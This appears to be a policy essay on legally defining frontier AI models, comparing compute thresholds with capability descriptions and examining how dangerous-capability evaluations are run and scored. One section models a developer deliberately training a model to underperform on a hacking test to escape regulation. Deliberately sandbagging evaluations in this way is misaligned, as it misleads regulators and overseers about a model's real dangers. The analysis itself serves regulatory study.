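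Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that poor fit is inherent in rules. A rule is a generalization that officials follow even when the result doesn't serve the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. If officials instead judged each driver's sense of responsibility, the age would be only a rule of thumb. Even a rule that fits perfectly today may give the wrong result in a situation its drafters didn't foresee.

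On this account, California's 10^26 is a real rule, and the EU's 10^25, which a provider can rebut, is a weaker one.

Schauer also points out that officials may find it easier to narrow a rule than to widen it. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can let in a well-behaved guide dog without much controversy, but using the same sign to exclude a bear looks more like making a new rule. Similarly, under a law with a compute threshold, a regulator could quietly decline to pursue a harmless weather model above the threshold, but it would need explicit authority, such as the Commission's power of designation, to regulate a dangerous model below it.

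### The case for a compute number

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. They accept that it is a crude proxy for risk and base much of their case on its practical advantages.

Training compute is easy to measure, and companies already estimate the total before training because they have to budget for it. A regulator can therefore require precautions during the training run, such as protecting the model from theft, without waiting for test results.

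Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check the compute figure, because they know how much computing they have sold to a developer and don't need to see the training data or the model's design. In practice, governments have mostly relied on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to confirm reported compute or discover undisclosed runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a state working group, notes that outsiders may be able to repeat a risk evaluation, while checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. A published test could therefore be easier to verify than a compute total once a model is available.

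Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model, and so probably a less dangerous one. But the developer might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

Finally, the more compute a developer uses, the more it spends. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most start-ups. This advantage fades as computing gets cheaper. They cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, 10^26 operations would cost about $7 million by 2031.

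A numeric threshold still has to define in words which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent and in the largest typical case about 14 percent. California counts both. A model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and another 14 percent of fine-tuning would total about 1.08 × 10^26, so it would exceed a threshold of 10^26 under California's method but not under theirs.

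*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also argues that compute thresholds help with dangers nobody has found yet. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. If a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability in a new model, a capability description may not cover the model, but a compute threshold would still bring it to a regulator's attention.

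Heim and Koessler call compute an initial filter that should trigger notification and testing. The test results would then determine most of the safety measures a developer must take. Heim and Koessler compare this with the approach of American environmental regulators, who check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before doing a full risk assessment. The California report also says that compute thresholds should not be used alone.

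A second stage of testing can release the weather model that the filter caught by accident, but it can't catch the small hacking model, because only models above the compute threshold are tested. Compute is most useful as a filter if models below the threshold are rarely dangerous, or if some other part of the law can cover the ones that are.

### The case for describing the danger

Legislators who are worried about models that help people make biological weapons can name that capability in the law. The California report recommends starting with a threshold that matches the law's purpose, and gives the example of lead in toys. American law limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Laboratories test for it, so regulators don't have to estimate the lead content from the toy's price or the size of the factory. A good test for dangerous capabilities would let AI regulators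 do something similar.

A capability description can also keep working when developers change how they build models. The May 2024 version of California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model from 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research suggesting that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer in 2027 could match the 2024 model with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. The description would still cover the new model, even though its compute would be below the numeric threshold. This wording also avoids the moving standard in the EU's definition because it compares models with those from a fixed year.

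Legislators later dropped the performance clause and added a $100 million cost floor, which made the definition narrower and easier to apply.

A regulator can lower an outdated threshold, but the metric itself can also become outdated. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the supercomputer controls of the 1990s eventually needed a new metric because operations per second no longer identified the machines that mattered. For several years the controls were "ineffective at best". Training compute could also become outdated as a metric if developers get more of a model's ability from computation after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that does not govern what happens after training.

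But not every capability description refers to a danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, and acknowledges that some systems may be dangerous in particular areas despite poor general scores. General performance is still a proxy for risk, and it is harder to measure than compute. The argument for capability wording is strongest when it refers to a specific harmful ability for which a reliable test exists.

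### Fair notice and delegation

A company that faces penalties should be able to find out in advance what the law requires. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to tell people what it requires. Diver mentions a 1969 case in which a university's rule against "misconduct" gave students too little guidance. In a 1980 Oregon case, a dental board had no grounds to revoke a dentist's license for "unprofessional conduct" because neither the statute nor any regulation had identified the conduct as forbidden.

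Vague wording is riskier in a ban with criminal penalties than in a duty to publish a report, because courts read criminal statutes narrowly. How clear a phrase is also depends on who reads it. Diver notes that if every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the phrase would be as clear as an explicit age limit. Frontier developers are a small group of experts, and if they came to agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a description that looked vague to everyone else might be clear enough to them.

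Vague wording also gives more power to whoever interprets it. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) defends rules partly as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. Legislators make most of the decision themselves when they write 10^26 into a statute, but leave much of it to an agency or a court when they write "high levels of performance".

The US Congress may no longer be able to leave a term undefined and rely on an agency to define it. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an energy law covering "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy decided in 2010 included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that anything above one horsepower wasn't small, but the court accepted the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright* (2024). A judge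 hearing the same dispute now would probably decide which definition fits the statute better, unless Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by explicitly authorizing an agency to write and update the definition. The authorization has to be broad enough, because permission to change a compute figure might not let the agency switch to a different measure. But if the authorization is extremely broad, opponents can argue that Congress has given away its power to make law. As of 2024, the Supreme Court had struck down statutes on that ground in only two cases, both in 1935, so this is a smaller risk under existing doctrine than the loss of deference.

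### When a firm redesigns its product

Companies can change their products, which the argument so far has mostly treated as fixed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), another survey, observes that people devise schemes to get around simple legal commands, as they do with taxes.

A simple model shows when this is worthwhile. Let *C* be the cost of changing the feature that the law measures, *V* the value lost because the product is worse, and *B* the burden of being covered. A firm that cares only about money redesigns when

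*C* + *V* < *B*.

The extra duty on Chinese telecommunications cables, for example, was 25 percent, or about 51 cents, on a cable worth $2.05, but nothing on one worth $2.00. If the manufacturer could use slightly cheaper connectors and sell the cable for $2.00, it would avoid 51 cents in duty by giving up five cents of value.

Suppose that being covered by an AI law would cost a developer $5 million. One version of the law covers models that score at least 80 percent on a public hacking test, and the developer's model scores 84. Training it to do badly on a few types of test question would cost $200,000, plus $300,000 in lost sales. Another version covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer could cut its planned run to 0.99 × 10^26. The smaller run would also save money on computing, at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, so *C* is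 negative. The sales figures are invented.

| What the law measures | Original plan | *C* ($ million) | *V* ($ million) | *C* + *V* ($ million) | Redesign if *B* is $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, threshold 80 | 84 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Training compute, threshold 10^26 | 1.02 × 10^26 | −2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Training compute, threshold 10^26 | 1.20 × 10^26 | −14.7 | 39.2 | 24.5 | No |

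The test score is easy to change, and changing it leaves the model about as dangerous as before. Compute is tied to performance, so a developer that planned to go well over the threshold would lose too much by staying under it. But a developer that planned to go only slightly over would lose little by stopping earlier, because it had presumably chosen the size at which a little more computing would bring in about as much money as it cost. If the net loss grows with the square of the cut, as it does in the table, developers with plans of up to about 1.08 × 10^26 would trim them.

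The result in the last row assumes that the developer cannot recover the lost performance another way. *Beyond Training* reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Suppose the developer could recover all the lost sales by spending $16 million on longer answers over the life of the model. After the $14.7 million saving on training, staying below the threshold would cost only $1.3 million. The developer would then choose to stay below it, and the law would not cover the resulting model even though it was as capable as the original.

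Raising the cost of being covered has a similar effect. If it were $30 million, even the developer in the last row would cut its run. This supports Heim and Koessler's advice to attach cheaper duties to cruder measures, since developers have less reason to avoid cheaper duties.

A vague description changes the calculation because the developer can't be sure that a redesign will work. Let *p* be the chance that a court or regulator would decide that the original model is covered, and *q* the chance after the redesign. If being covered costs the same *B*, redesigning is worthwhile only when

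*C* + *V* < (*p* − *q*) × *B*.

Suppose a law covers models "able to give substantial help with hacking", and being covered would cost a developer $5 million. The developer could remove some training data at a total cost of $2 million, which its lawyers think would reduce the chance of coverage from 70 percent to 50 percent. That reduction is worth only $1 million, so the developer leaves the data in. With a clear line, the same change would have reduced the chance from 100 percent to zero and saved the full $5 million, so the developer would have made it. Uncertainty therefore discourages small redesigns made only to avoid the law.

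It also gives developers a reason to spend money arguing that they aren't covered. If $1 million for lawyers and expert witnesses would reduce a developer's chance of being covered from 70 percent to 40 percent, the developer gains $1.5 million without changing the model. A cautious developer may have the opposite incentive. If it had only a 10 percent chance of being covered, but would lose $80 million in penalties and business if it guessed wrong, its expected loss would be $8 million, so it would rather spend $5 million complying with a law that probably doesn't apply to it.

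### Predictions to test

If this account is right, products should cluster just below numeric limits. The cluster should be large where the measured feature is cheap to change and the burden is heavy. Where the feature is tied to performance, most products in the cluster should be ones that would otherwise have been slightly above the limit. If products don't cluster, that would suggest that redesign costs more than it saves, or that firms expect officials to pursue them anyway.

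Functional wording should produce less clustering and more litigation over what the words mean, with experts giving evidence about how people use a product. Numbers should also lead to some disputes, mainly about what to measure and how. If courts argued as often and as long about millimeters as about phrases like "of a kind used for telecommunications", the case for numbers would be much weaker.

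Firms are likely to seek exclusions under either kind of definition, because exclusions let them avoid coverage. They can redesign a product to fit an exclusion, argue that it already fits, or ask for a new one. Diver expects the defenders of an arbitrary rule to spend their time resisting such requests and to grant some of them. If Schauer is right that officials find it easier to narrow a rule than to widen it, exclusions will probably accumulate, and officials will probably need explicit legal powers to bring redesigned products back under the rule.

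## Measurements of how well training compute tracks capability

A compute threshold works as a proxy for capability only if developers can count operations consistently and the total is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Operations are easy to count for a simple training run but harder to count for newer training methods. A hundredfold difference in compute between two models is a good guide to their difference in capability, but a twofold difference is a poor one.

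### Estimating a training run

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running it forward costs about two operations per parameter. During training, the computer then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about four more. The total is therefore

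*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an old model, from 2024, but its figures are public. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined compute thresholds for the European Commission's research service in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Their more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1, which allows for the extra work of handling long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent from the simpler calculation.

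By either calculation, the model's training compute is nearly four times the EU's 10^25 threshold, so the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Its compute is well below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, as in the first section's example. If it uses the chips' top speed, it also has to multiply by the share of that speed they achieved, usually between 20 and 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 chips with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second each. If they averaged 40 percent of that, the run would have taken about 67 days.

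On 23 models where both methods could be used, their results differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A gap of that size would not change Llama 3.1's legal position, but it could determine whether a model near a threshold is covered. A developer might get 8.5 × 10^24 from one method and 1.2 × 10^25 from the other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow the developer to use either method, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold.

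The formula's result for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, depends on which parameters are counted. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both the EU and American thresholds. Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters, since the model doesn't use the others to process that token.

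How to count low-precision arithmetic is more debatable. The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses. Erben and colleagues suggest that for some models with one-bit parameters the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, which would reduce a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. But they derive that figure from energy savings, and the Commission's rule would probably not allow a lower count for operations that use less energy.

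### Which operations count

The formula describes one long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now also train models on the models' own attempts at tasks and on the outputs of other models, including larger ones. The EU AI Act's preamble says that total training compute includes computation meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data. The Commission and its outside experts still disagree about some details.

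| Computation spent on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, but minor items need no detailed tracking |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed or exploratory runs | Does not count | Does not count |
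| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training models that are later combined | Counts for every model | Depends on how the developer combines them |

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it based on the results. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move in training and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would leave out more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues count both, because the practice games were of little use for training any other program.

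Heim and Koessler leave out fine-tuning because it uses little compute compared with pre-training. Llama 3.1 fits that reasoning, since Erben and colleagues estimate that one major stage of its fine-tuning used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. But the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. The newer study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim co-authored, counts compute used both during and after pre-training.

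The compute used to generate synthetic data can be just as significant. In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimated that generating data for one model, phi-4, took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another quarter of that to generate private training data. The total is about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If the developer published the data, the Commission's exemption for publicly accessible data would apparently bring the total back to 8.5 × 10^24, even though the model would be the same.

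Neither set of rules counts compute used for experiments whose only benefit is what the developer's staff learn from them. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations on such experiments and 9 × 10^24 on the final run, and stay below the EU threshold. This is arguably reasonable, since developers also learn from other companies' published research, and nobody would add the compute behind that research to their totals. But it favors companies that can afford many private experiments.

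Distillation is harder to account for. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters, and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. A law that counts only the smaller model's training leaves out the larger model's compute, which contributed to the smaller model's abilities. Adding all of the larger model's training compute would overcount, because a tiny model that summarizes text messages on a phone would count as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to decide how much of the larger model's training compute to attribute to the smaller one. They would instead count the compute the larger model uses to produce material for that specific smaller model.

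The training compute attributed to a combined model can differ tenfold depending on the counting rule. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's guidelines count the training of all ten, for a total of 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, or 10^25 operations, because joining models adds much less capability than training one model ten times as long. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

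### The Commission's two indicative numbers

The guidelines also contain two numbers that are only indicative. One is the 10^23 marker for general-purpose models, which the Commission chose because it did not think it could list the capabilities that define these models. It based the number on eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, seven of which were trained with about 10^23 operations or more.

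A model can exceed the marker without being general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. A model below the marker is still general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

The other number applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers this likely when the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more computation.

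If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a model like Llama 3.1 would therefore be below the cutoff if Meta had disclosed the original's compute, but could be above it if Meta hadn't.

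The one-third cutoff may also be too high. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by using reinforcement learning to train an existing model to reason. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 10 percent to 71 percent. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the original model's pre-training. If an outside company had done the same work, its compute use would have been well below the cutoff. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, but the company could not have predicted that decision from the cutoff.

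### How closely capability follows compute

The most direct evidence concerns *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly tend to have lower loss. But loss does not directly measure anything legislators worry about. Compute also helps predict a model's average score across many tasks, though Erben and colleagues describe that correlation as weak. They find compute unreliable for predicting performance on a single task, which matters for a law about biological weapons because such a law is mainly concerned with a few tasks.

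Epoch AI also maintains a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch estimated it from the models' benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. These errors give some idea of how much training compute varies among models with similar scores.

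| Model | Actual training compute | Compute estimated from scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Qwen-2.5 72B's training compute was below the EU threshold, but it performed like a typical model above it. The sample is small. Epoch also made the task easier by leaving out reasoning models and calibrating the method only on fairly efficient models, so the spread across all models is probably wider. Even so, a 2.2-fold error is unimportant when comparing models trained with 10^23 and 10^26 operations, a thousandfold difference.

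The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. The nine-month doubling from better algorithms, described in the previous section, is a rough average. Erben and colleagues point out that measuring efficiency at the largest scale is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to be sudden.

Progress can also be much faster on one skill than in general. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers later raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 percent by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, which added about 2 percent to its training compute. Small models like this still seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects, but someone who wants help with a single dangerous task may not need that ability.

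None of these studies measured risk. A model could get better at answering chemistry questions without becoming much more useful to a person who has no laboratory. More benchmark scores would clarify the link between compute and capability, but a legislator could not infer from them how much harm to expect from a model trained with 10^26 operations.

### Reasoning, tools and longer answers

Epoch AI uses OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, to show how unevenly compute contributes to capability. It compared o1's high-effort version with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks the reasoning training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using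 the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an informed guess. The comparison also combines two changes, because o1 both had more training and uses more computation on each answer. Still, other research supports the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At a factor of ten, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25.

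The gap may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch reported in 2025 that this compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Two more tenfold increases would take reasoning training from a tenth of pre-training compute to ten times as much. Laws that count reinforcement learning would then include most of the compute behind these gains, and more reasoning models would cross the thresholds.

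Training compute does not include the computation a model uses to answer questions. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 1,000-token answer from a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. If the model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, the total rises to about 8 × 10^16. A billion answers of that length would use about 8 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

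Tools can add capability after training. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it much better at programming. Epoch found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without. A count of training operations does not capture these gains, but a capability test could if it included the tools.

### Whether the largest runs still produce the best models

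GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a large model disappointing its developer. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. This is an outsider's account of OpenAI's view and covers only coding, but coding is commercially important and close to the hacking skills that worry legislators.

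GPT-5 followed that summer. Earlier GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the pattern, but OpenAI reversed the trend.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all this. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the highest compute spending. The companies that can afford the largest training runs also use the most efficient methods, and Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less. Reasoning training also works best on a strong pre-trained model, which takes a lot of compute to produce.

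This claim is hard to check against public data. Epoch AI's list has 33 models, but Epoch rates only nine of its compute estimates as high-precision. Eight models have no estimate at all, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest. The largest known training run on the list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The public data therefore don't show whether Grok-3 used more compute than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

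Epoch derived many of the other compute estimates from benchmark scores, so using them to show that compute predicts performance would be circular. The problem is worst for GPT-4.5, because this method would understate the compute used to train a disappointing model. Epoch's figure for Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model, also depends partly on performance. The developer's statement implied 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but Epoch assumed at least 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. That assumption moved Inflection-2.5 from below the EU threshold to above it.

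Defenders of compute thresholds are probably right that the best models are usually among those trained with the most compute. The GPT-4.5 case suggests only that the model with the largest training run need not be the best at everything. A compute threshold can therefore give a regulator early notice of new capabilities, but it can miss some models with a particular dangerous ability, because later developers can reproduce that ability with less compute.

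Almost all these models also date from before developers had much reason to stay below a threshold. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to encourage compute-efficient techniques. If thresholds have that effect, models just below them could be more capable than older data would predict.

### How many models cross each threshold

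Epoch identified 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among releases up to about the middle of 2025. It found another 22 that were probably below the threshold but may have exceeded it. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects model counts for later years from trends in investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of new models. Its middle projection matches the forecast that Crowell & Moring reported. Its low scenario assumes that investment in the largest computing clusters stops growing at about $30 billion, and its high scenario assumes that a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will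 exceed the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028.

| Source | Threshold | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, list | 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| Epoch AI, list | 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2, one of them speculative |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI, projection | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |
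| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |

A regulator could face more models than Epoch projects, because Epoch includes only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and counts DeepSeek-R1 and its base model as one. Of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, Epoch considered only 156 notable.

Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, reviewing it twice a year and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On Epoch's middle projection, even 10^26 would cover more models than that by the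 start of 2027, so the Commission would soon have to raise it again.

A threshold could instead rise automatically. Erben and colleagues discuss, as one option, setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Based on Grok-3, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 and would have covered six of the 25 models for which Epoch gives a figure. It would have covered Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model from 2025. Epoch estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although its range extends up to 10^26.

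An automatic threshold would also give developers a way to influence the law. Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold. If a company announced a training run of 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and every model between the old and new thresholds would lose its presumption of high-impact capabilities, including any that the same company was about to release.

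## Evidence on whether regulators can test for a capability

A law that describes a capability avoids the uncertain link between compute and capability, but someone has to find out whether a particular model fits the description. If the law covers models that can help a novice make a biological weapon, a regulator first has to turn that phrase into tasks that a model can attempt safely. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called *elicitation*, and compare its score with a pass mark. If the result is unclear, someone still has to decide whether the law covers the model.

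AI companies already take these steps under their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, describes High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets capability thresholds. Both companies report their findings in *system cards*, the documents they publish with new models.

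These policies are useful tests of capability wording, but under easier conditions than a law would face, because the companies judge their own models and can rewrite the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes that include updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### From a description to a pass mark

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company tested for this in Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, so it relies partly on four sets of questions about laboratory work and what goes wrong in it.

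| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge pass mark is the score for giving the experts' most common answer to every question. The other three pass marks are roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80 percent of the experts tested. Astra passed three of the four tests after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

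The threshold concerns novices, but the pass marks come from experts. A model that scores below most virologists could still greatly help someone who knows no virology, while a person who can't handle the equipment might get no help even from a model that answers every question. Studies that compare people doing laboratory work with and without a model provide more direct evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of this kind might change its conclusion.

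The samples are also small. Only 12 scientists took the test on unpublished protocols, so its pass mark depends on the scores of a few people near the top. A model with a 75 percent chance of answering each tacit knowledge question correctly would reach the 80 percent pass mark on a 60-question test by chance more than a fifth of the time.

Pass marks are harder to justify for the Critical threshold, which covers helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI uses proxies for this ability, such as predicting how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. It set the pass mark for that test at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI says such a mark is difficult to set, and a developer facing penalties would surely ask why it wasn't 0.50 or 0.70.

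### How hard the testers try

OpenAI calls its test scores a lower bound, because more prompting, more training or longer runs could bring out abilities the testers missed. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers their scores. On the tacit knowledge test, counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 percent and put it above the pass mark.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves out questions a model refuses. If refusals explain the whole gap between OpenAI's two scores, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused 16. SecureBio's method would then give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent. A law with a threshold of 88 percent would cover the model under OpenAI's adjusted method but not under SecureBio's. Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that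 the public version refuses, but the developer must supply it.

Scores also rise with the number of attempts. In SRE-Bench, models must work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. A threshold of 60 percent would have covered Sol only if the rules allowed several attempts. Hackers can often try again after failing, so the score from several attempts probably better indicates the danger.

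Some abilities appear only after a long run. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it web access and up to 64 copies of itself. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a regulator that stopped the test after one day would have recorded a failure. That first success was against a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

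The *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, suggests that Anthropic gave the model too small a token budget on a biology test about designing RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours, worth $300 to $750 at the review's estimated wage of $150 to $250 an hour. The review asks Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how its score changes with spending.

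A law could fix the budget at, say, $10,000 of computing per test, so that different testers would get similar results. But this would add a number that becomes outdated as models get cheaper to run. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. The same $10,000 would therefore buy about three times as many successes after one change of model.

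### Benchmarks that fill up

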